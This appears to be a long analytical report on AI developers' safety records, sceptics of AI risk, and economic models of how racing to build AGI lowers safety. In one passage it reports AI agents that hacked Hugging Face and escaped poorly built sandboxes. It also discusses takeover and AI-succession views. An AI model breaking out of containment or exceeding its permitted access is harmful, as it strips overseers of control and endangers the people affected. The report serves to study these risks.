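
The most important gap in the index is Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has no grade, did not sign at Seoul in 2024 and was not on METR's list at the end of 2025. The strongest open-weight developer therefore has no score on any of the measures used here, though this does not prove that it neglects safety. Moonshot is subject to the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which do not require testing for catastrophic risks.

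More is known about Amazon, which signed the Seoul commitments and has published a framework. On that measure it is ahead of Mistral and all three Chinese companies in the index. But having a framework doesn't show how good Amazon's tests are, and this one may not suit Ergo, which anyone can download, because it was written for models that customers could use only through Amazon's servers.

Young laboratories are harder still to judge, because much of the index consists of checks on models that the public can already use, and a young laboratory may have released none. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with the declared aim of building a safe superintelligence and no other product. They argued that this would shield the company from short-term commercial pressure. In effect they accepted the claim that competition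 harms safety and tried to organise a company around it. If the company succeeded, the first model it released for reviewers to check might also be its most dangerous.

### Weighting the grades

Two thirds of the companies in the index have a D+ or worse, which suggests that most developers neglect safety, but the three with the best grades also make the strongest models. The plain average of the nine scores is 1.27, a D. If those three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together have an 80% chance of building the first AGI, in equal shares, and the other six share the remaining 20%, weighting the scores by those chances gives an average of 2.0, a C. The same weights give only 0.96, a D-, in existential safety, because the leaders' grades there are so low. For someone who cares only about how safe the winner of the race is, the leaders' tests and frameworks are somewhat reassuring, but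 their plans for AGI are not.

The weights change again if any developer that reaches a dangerous level could cause a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three best companies would have a 1% chance of causing one at that level, and each of the other six a 5% chance. If only the three leaders reached it, the total risk would be about 3%. If all nine did, and the risks were independent, it would be about 29%, most of it from the other six. The leaders could lower that figure by using their head start to warn others or build defences, but they would have little time if the followers were only a few months behind.

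Anthropic and OpenAI compete as closely as any two developers, yet they have the two highest scores. This does not fit the simple claim that the companies racing hardest are the most careless. However, the two might score even higher if they did not compete with each other. They also have more staff than a small laboratory and face more scrutiny from governments and customers, which could hide the effect of competition.

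Money does not explain the differences either. xAI scored lower than Z.ai, even though SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 valued it at about $250 billion. Meta and Alibaba, two of the largest technology companies in the world, got a D+ and a D-. Company leaders' beliefs about the danger probably matter as well. Mistral, which came last, was also the company that the reviewers found most dismissive of the risks of advanced AI.

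## Developers who reject safety concerns

A developer can neglect safety without thinking that the danger is imaginary. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave its executives a presentation on how AI companies might avoid a catastrophic arms race. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Hedley's later account from the *New Yorker*, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "How do we win?" This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, Brockman was indifferent to the problem and did not dispute that it was real.

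A large enough fine gives a company that is indifferent to safety a reason to test its models. A company that rejects safety concerns as unfounded may also pay for the tests, but it is more likely than an indifferent one to do the minimum and to campaign against the law.

It also matters which safety concerns a developer rejects. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft makers test a great deal, so a company run on LeCun's principles might be very careful about ordinary accidents and still do no research on losing control of AI.

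### The four dismissive projects of 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues labelled four of their 72 projects dismissive, and the four had quite different reasons.

Cerenaut Research, an Australian company, wrote that it was not worried about "paperclip maximizers", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into them. It thought groups warning of extinction might do more harm than good by distracting people from the harm AI was already doing. Cerenaut did worry about job losses, racial bias and misinformation.

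Jeff Hawkins, who led the American company Numenta and its HTM project, wrote, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." He also thought that intelligent machines, through their uses in energy, medicine and space travel, might be necessary for humanity's survival, which would make delay in building them the main danger.

Eray Özkural, the founder of the Turkish project Omega, called the risk "comical". He thought the people spreading fear were capturing research money and trying to stop those they disagreed with from building AI. Suzanne Gildert of Sanctuary AI in Canada, which wanted to build robots indistinguishable from people, said it was better to have more intelligence in the world. She described AGI as a mirror that would let our civilisation ask deep questions about itself.

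None of these projects had more than about 30 full-time staff in 2020, and none is among today's leading developers. But more influential people now make similar arguments.

### "The danger is unreal or far off"

LeCun thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, cannot lead to human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his view that Silicon Valley has hypnotised itself into believing otherwise. He expects AI to improve gradually in many separate fields, so that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He also attributes recent accidents to bad engineering. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July had done what people asked of them. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes,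 the closed environments that should have contained them.

The explanation about sandboxes may well be right, but it is not very reassuring. LeCun says that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, some of the world's richest developers failed to take precautions they could have taken, which is close to what the industry's critics say. They would also need much better sandboxes for stronger models.

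LeCun's technical argument also has a gap. In Seoul he said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those are two of the main skills that AI research needs, so a model that excelled only at these could still help to build a more capable successor. His doubts also concern language models rather than human-level AI in general, and he wants AMI Labs to surpass them with systems that understand the physical world. If it succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason to think AI is safe, and his case for safety will depend on progress being slow enough for people to develop standards in time.

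The other two winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disagree with LeCun. In November 2026, Bengio warned that "we're racing towards huge dangers" in a CBS News piece of the same title. This two-to-one split doesn't settle the question, but it means that LeCun's eminence is no reason to dismiss the concern.

Some sceptics do not sell AI models. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French public research institute, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". He objects that it has become the dominant way of talking about AI, which he thinks harms young people and technological development, but he does not call the idea absurd. Someone could agree with him that the danger gets too much attention and still want every large developer to test its models.

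Arthur Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral, one of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. In September 2026 Mensch said that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). This charge resembles LeCun's point about the sandboxes, and implies that a competent company can keep its systems safe without slowing down. Mistral is a less convincing example of such a company because it has not reported any tests for dangerous abilities.

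### "Safety rules serve the incumbents"

Mistral and other European companies also accuse their American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). LeCun has accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the development of the strongest models as "regulatory capture", which happens when companies bend rules meant for the public good to their own advantage.

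In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed existential risk, tech ethics, and trust and safety among the ideas he called enemies. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". In an essay a few months earlier, he had compared supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition, who included both sincere Baptists and bootleggers who got rich from the ban on alcohol.

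Alexander, a blogger who has worried about AI for many years, replies that the warnings are sincere. Researchers outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and several people have left good jobs to say so. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in 2017 he talked about an arms race in which companies neglect safety. LeCun does not support the related theory that companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. He calls such talk "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

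This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are a trick, but not a full answer to Andreessen, because sincere people can support a rule that also enriches them. A safety law that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million. Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small developers. The effect on competition is a reason to design rules carefully, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. Those who make the accusation also have interests. Mistral is behind and would gain if nobody regulated the race, and Andreessen's firm has invested in Mistral, xAI and OpenAI.

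Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the firm, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe its aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI. The PAC backed a federal ban on state AI laws without an equivalent national standard to replace them.

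By October 2026 the campaign was in trouble. Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter, Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and Conway regretted donating. The group's largest known effort was to spend $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the man who beat him has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. It had spent $28.4 million in total, and it and its affiliates still had more than $20 million. Anthropic was backing an opposing group, Public First, which had just given another $3 million to help Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long supported AI safety laws.

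Hashim and Irwin's newsletter had reported critically on the super PAC, and they are not neutral about its failure, but the sums come from official filings. Donating to the super PAC does not prove that the donor rejects safety concerns. Brockman's company was publishing safety research and paying for outside tests while he helped fund opposition to regulation.

### "AI should succeed us"

A smaller group accepts that AI may replace people and does not regard this as a disaster. Its best-known member is Richard Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a method by which machines learn from rewards. He argued that succession is inevitable in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* and again in a podcast interview in September 2025. He says nobody can make decisions for humanity as a whole, so nobody can stop the research. He also says that researchers will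 eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He thinks people could be proud of such successors, much as parents are of their children.

Sutton's first premise depends on politics and could change. Governments have agreed on some things, such as limits on nuclear tests, despite their other disagreements. Even if succession were inevitable, it might go badly. A machine that takes power might feel nothing and care about nothing that Sutton values, and the people it displaced would have had no say. Someone who hopes for worthy successors therefore has a strong reason to support alignment research, since a careless developer is unlikely to produce them by luck.

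Effective accelerationism, a loose online movement that began in 2022, bases a broader version of this view on physics. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life that capture ever more energy, and that people should help intelligence to spread instead of holding it back. The founders wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. But an outcome isn't desirable just because physical laws favour it. Disease also spreads by natural processes, and doctors are still right to fight it.

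Paul Rosenbloom, who led an academic AGI project called Sigma, said in 2013 that he saw no choice but to take the ethical high ground, even if machines might eventually supersede people. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not classify him as dismissive of safety concerns.

The next table shows how recently each of the main sceptics expressed his view and what stake he has in AI development.

| Person | Latest statement | Connection to a developer |
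|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | October 2026 | Chairs AMI Labs |
| Arthur Mensch | September 2026 | Runs Mistral |
| David Sacks | Late 2026 | Advises the US president |
| Marc Andreessen | Manifesto in 2023; his firm funded Leading the Future in 2025 | His firm invests in several developers |
| Richard Sutton | September 2025 | Joined Keen Technologies, a small AGI start-up, in 2023 |
| Guillaume Verdon | 2023 | Runs Extropic, which designs AI chips |

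Only Mensch runs a company that the index grades, Mistral, and its models are some way behind the best. Andreessen probably has more influence, because his firm has invested in several companies, though not all of them share his opinions. Its investments include the safety-minded start-up Safe Superintelligence.

### Alleged hostility at xAI and OpenAI

A company's leaders can take the danger seriously in public while its safety staff are ignored or pushed out. Former employees have accused xAI of something like this. In February 2026 *The Verge* reported that one called its safety organisation dead and another said Elon Musk, who runs the company, equated safety with censorship. The Future of Life Institute later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found that xAI had no procedure for deciding how to handle the release of a model that crossed one of the company's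 own danger thresholds.

The two anonymous former employees may have had grudges, and the institute had no questionnaire from xAI. But xAI has published no technical research on extreme risks, which fits what they said. The case is unusual because Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. If the reports are accurate, he is roughly LeCun's opposite, since he believes AI could cause extinction but resists the everyday work of restricting what a model will do.

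The facts are more disputed at OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside tester, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

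Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI had good reason to protect its secrets, and Hashim and Irwin reported a week later that the company had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. A researcher can also break a sensible rule while doing useful safety work. Without seeing the messages to METR, outsiders cannot tell whether the punishment was fair. For safety, the company's motive may matter less than how the remaining staff react. If they now hesitate to tell outside testers about problems, the tests will be worse, even if OpenAI only meant to stop leaks. The episode is weak evidence of hostility to safety itself, because OpenAI still employs safety researchers and has some of the most thorough outside testing in the industry.

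### How many researchers dismiss the concern

LeCun and Jordan are famous partly because their position is unusual. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues ran the latest in a series of large surveys of AI researchers, which 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences answered. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted the field to give more priority to safety research.

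So at most 28% did not want more priority for safety research, and that figure must include people who were content with the present amount or had no opinion. The share who think the subject is misguided is presumably much smaller. In the 2020 survey of AGI projects, 4 of the 34 projects with a known stance on safety (12%) were dismissive of it. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that open rejection is a minority view.

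The survey may exaggerate the concern, because researchers who worry about AI have more reason to respond. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends its methods in its *FAQ* and argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate them. The question also combined extinction with loss of power, so the answers do not show how many researchers expect everyone to die. The answers predate the incidents of 2026, which have probably made researchers more worried.

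Some of the dismissal may come from not knowing the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. But it could also be that people who are not worried have no reason to read about the subject. Unfamiliarity does not explain LeCun's dismissal, since he has debated these questions in public for years.

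### Whether hostility adds much risk

Releasing a dangerous model without testing it has the same result whether the company's managers dismissed the danger or never thought about it. Silent developers are also much more common than dismissive ones. In the 2020 survey, 38 projects had no known position on safety and four were dismissive. Even if each dismissive project were twice as dangerous as each silent one, the four would account for only about 17% of the risk from these 42 projects. The gap in numbers is probably smaller today among leading developers, most of which at least say they care about safety, but neglect still looks like the larger problem.

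Hostility to safety concerns can matter more after a warning. An indifferent company may start testing after an embarrassing accident or a customer complaint. A company that is sure no AI could escape its control can explain away every incident, and may repair one sandbox after another without asking whether its models are becoming harder to contain. It will also struggle to recruit safety researchers who could change its mind.

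The greatest additional risk is probably political. A developer that neglects safety endangers people mainly through its own models, while a successful campaign against safety laws lowers the standard for every developer, including those willing to comply. Leading the Future campaigned against such laws and had achieved little by October 2026, but a similar group with better timing could succeed. Public refusals to slow down can also weaken voluntary agreements, because a company that would accept a delay only if its rivals did too may take one refusal as a reason to continue. Mistral is probably too far behind Anthropic and OpenAI for its refusal to affect them this way, but they would find it much harder to ignore a refusal from a company level with them.

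## Why a race to be first lowers safety

A developer can take the danger of AI seriously and still cut its safety work to stay ahead of a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) uses a short mathematical model to explain how this can happen. Several later models of the race build on this one.

### The model

In a model of the race, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner's safety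 is 0.7, the chance of a disaster is 30%.

Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, the speed a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety. A team with a lead of 1 could be completely safe and still tie with an equally determined rival that took no precautions. A lead of 0.3 would make up for 30% of the lost speed. If complete safety took an extra year, a three-month lead would count as about 0.25. If it took an extra six weeks, the same lead would count as about 2, and the leader could be completely safe and still stay ahead.

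Each team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without disliking its rival, for example if it is a company that expects the rival's AGI to destroy its business. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two competing states, uses the more neutral name "winner's advantage" for the same quantity.

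### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by d, and the leader chooses safety s. More safety gives the leader a better chance of success, but it also lowers the leader's score and makes it easier to overtake. The follower has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader wins and succeeds with probability s, so the follower gets (1 − e) × s on average.
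- It can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − d. It then wins and succeeds with that probability, so it gets almost s − d.

A rival gains nothing by overtaking the leader as long as s − d is no more than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1, and still win. It has no reason to choose less, because that would only add to the risk.

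With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it stays behind or overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower would expect 0.4 by staying behind and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The follower now gets nothing from the leader's success, so if the leader's safety were 0.4, the follower would overtake with safety just under 0.1, accepting a 90% risk of disaster.

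Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager confirm it as a special case of a more general model and add that the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. That is 0.3 in the example with enmity of 0.5 and zero in the one with enmity of 1. The follower is therefore less careful than the leader whenever there is any enmity. Human players who fell behind in a simplified race also behaved less safely, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In the model the follower loses, so its carelessness never causes a disaster directly, but it does harm by limiting how careful the leader can be.

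### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. They assumed that every capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, is equally likely, and let n be the number of teams.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But it also runs the extra risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), again capped at 1.

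If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety is x/(e × n − e + 1), capped at 1. A strong team can expect to be ahead, so it gives up some of its probable lead for safety, while a weak team can hope to win only by taking risks. If every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and the leader's safety is d/e, as before.

The table applies these formulas to a few cases and averages over all the capabilities the teams might have.

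| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

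Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Teams that know everything take risks whenever the top two are close, however strong both are, and that happens more often. Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as more knowledge bringing more danger, but they also discuss the exception in the first row, where capability and enmity are both low and teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves.

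Today's developers are probably closest to full knowledge, because public tests show roughly how their released models compare. Unreleased models are the main exception. The result is weak grounds for developers to hide their progress, because secrecy makes it harder to build trust and the result assumes that the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption and let luck affect the outcome. Their model is about states, but its equations could equally describe companies. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the team with the higher score wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and at 50 it wins 99%. In their main example, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, two closely matched teams gain so little from cutting corners that both become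 much more careful.

Nobody has measured how much the outcome of the AI race depends on developers' efforts rather than luck. Developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power, which suggests that effort largely determines the winner, but the lead has changed hands often, which suggests that luck matters too.

A larger lead does not reduce risk in every model either. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in earlier work by Eoghan Stafford and others, a larger lead reduced the risk when enmity was low but increased it when enmity was high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models states, the follower's restraint likewise depends on how hostile and capable it is. A team that sees losing as almost as bad as a disaster may gamble even when it is far behind.

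### Enmity, skill and the number of teams

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the original model. With two teams, full knowledge and a maximum capability of 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses their model to study a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing the race less bad.

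The risk also falls as µ rises, meaning that capability matters more relative to risk-taking. If µ is close to zero, all teams are about equally capable and the least careful one wins, so none of them takes any precautions. If µ is large, a team usually can't catch up with a more capable rival by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to raise µ, except perhaps steer research towards methods in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

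Extra teams make the race more dangerous in most cases. When everyone knows everything, the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. If teams know nothing, each extra team lowers the chance that any given team will win, and a team that is unlikely to win has less reason to worry about what would happen if it did.

The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 5% to 4%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. With full knowledge, the same change raises the risk from 12% to 27%.

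This seems to favour mergers, but the model treats a merger as one team fewer, and in practice the effect would depend on who merged. If the companies in second and third place combined their staff and computers, they might come closer to the leader and force it to take less care.

### More developers with the same resources

In the original model, each new team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. The more firms share the pool, the more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

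In a simple model of a race, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. Going faster then raises a firm's chance by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. A monopolist is certain to win, so it gains nothing in the race by speeding up. If one of two equal firms increases its speed by 10%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52.4%, a relative gain of 5%. If one of five equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 20% to about 21.6%, a relative gain of 8%.

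Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a hypothetical race, five firms compete for a $10 billion prize, with a 25% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each of them $20 billion. Each firm expects to gain $1.5 billion from the prize and lose $5 billion to the catastrophe, a net loss of $3.5 billion. If one firm dropped out and this lowered the risk only to 24%, that firm would expect to lose $4.8 billion with no chance of the prize. It does better by staying in, although all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

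This could explain why some company leaders keep building AGI while warning about it and asking for regulation. It doesn't prove they are sincere, because a leader who exaggerated the danger for other reasons could behave the same way.

The effect of extra money on the risk of catastrophe also depends on the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can lower the risk when there are few firms, because they spend part of the money on safety, but it raises the risk when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

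The number of developers can matter even when they don't share a fixed pool of computing power. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab keeps all its computing power when another joins. The labs choose what share of it to use for capability research during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. They use 11% when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

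These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger, more competition can lead each one to spend less on capability research, but the total risk still rises in all of Gan's examples, which go up to five labs.

### Rivalry and harm to others

Like the pizza shops, AI developers bear only part of the harm they may cause, whether or not they have rivals. Gan tries to separate the effect this has on safety from the effect of competition for the prize.

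In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. When Gan instead awards the prize by lottery, so that speed no longer helps a lab win it, the chance falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule.

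But the share of the gap attributed to competition depends on which cause is removed first. If each lab first takes full account of the danger its own research adds, while still competing for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, competition accounts for about 65% of the gap. This average share is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

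These percentages rest on assumptions, not measurements. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario. The more reliable result is that the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores most of the harm it does is much quicker to respond to a prize.

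### The price of computing power

Governments and cloud companies can influence the race through the price of computing power, or compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Their two main equations are:

- performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
- odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

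A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves results. The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

Suppose that compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles its use for both safety and performance, with α and β at 0.5. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 29%, because safety work doesn't keep up with the gain in performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19%. With identical developers, more expensive compute makes the race safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. A tax on AI chips could therefore help or harm, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for catastrophic risks.

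Subsidising one developer's compute can lower or raise safety, depending on the size of the discount. A small discount can make everyone less safe, since the developer may spend most of the extra compute on performance, and its rival may neglect safety to keep up. A very large discount leaves the rival unable to compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. Similarly, in the original model, a leader takes every precaution once its lead is large enough.

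Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most careful developer usually helps if it is far more careful than its rivals but can backfire if it is only slightly more careful. They solved many numerical examples to get their results, so there may be exceptions. For the finding about large discounts, they also assume that the favoured developer wants stronger AI only to win. A developer that wanted AGI as soon as possible for its own sake might spend the discount on speed.

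### How realistic are the assumptions?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Today, several companies sell models, and customers can switch between them. If the company in second place still makes good money, enmity is lower and the leader can be safer. In Gan's scenario, halving the advantage of arriving early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

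The danger grows, however, if losers can cause disasters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both teams contribute to overall safety. With equal contributions, enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses 45% less safety than it would if only the winner's safety mattered (unless the maximum safety level of 1 applies). Giving up a unit of speed adds only half a unit of overall safety, so each team relies more on the other to provide it. Assuming that only the winner's safety matters may therefore make the race look either more or less dangerous than it is.

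The teams also choose their level of safety only once, whereas real developers can revise that choice with each new model. A company might neglect safety at first and take far more care once its models became dangerous. Rivals can also respond to each other's choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a model in which such responses sometimes let two profit-seeking firms keep to a safe pace without government intervention.

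In the original model, safety only slows a team down. This is wrong for some kinds of safety work. Customers don't want a self-driving car that crashes often, for example, even if it drives fast. Jensen and colleagues allow for such cases by letting θ be zero or negative. Competition should then do little harm to safety and may even improve it. The original model better describes work that customers never notice, such as months of tests for rare but catastrophic failures.

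The model also leaves out one way that speed itself reduces safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers race, safety researchers have less time to work on each level of capability before the next one arrives. A company could keep the same share of its staff on safety and still know less about how to control each new model. Better safety research only partly solves this, because it makes speed less risky and so encourages labs to go faster. In Gan's model, that extra speed cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit of more productive safety research.

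The original model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, which fits human extinction but not a smaller accident that ruins only the company responsible. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models something closer to the smaller accident, with setbacks that make careless teams lose their gains. Suppose that in the two-team example a disaster hurts only the winner, and the loser gets 1 − e whether or not one occurs. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can then maintain safety of 0.8 instead of 0.6, because the follower no longer needs to fear the leader's mistakes and has less reason to overtake.

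*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a developer that suffers the catastrophe whether it moves first or second, so the catastrophe has no effect on its decision to go first. This is true only if the risk is the same whoever wins. Otherwise, a company has a reason to race if it believes it is more careful than its rival, and a reason to let the rival win if it knows it is less careful.

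Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams agree on how much risk a given level of safety carries. Some real developers think the danger is imaginary. A follower who believes this will take no precautions. To stay ahead of it, the leader must keep its safety at or below its lead, d, whatever the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

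## When rivals would slow down without being forced

Real developers can respond to each other, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if their competitors did too. Two papers from 2026 study whether companies that care only about their own profits would keep to such a bargain without a law, and how much difference a law would make. Their answers differ considerably, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether rivals can respond to each other.

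### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development, so a year at full speed adds 1. As safety improves, the level of AI capability the world can handle rises at a constant speed, g, which is slower than full-speed development. There is no danger while both firms are at or below this threshold. If either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.

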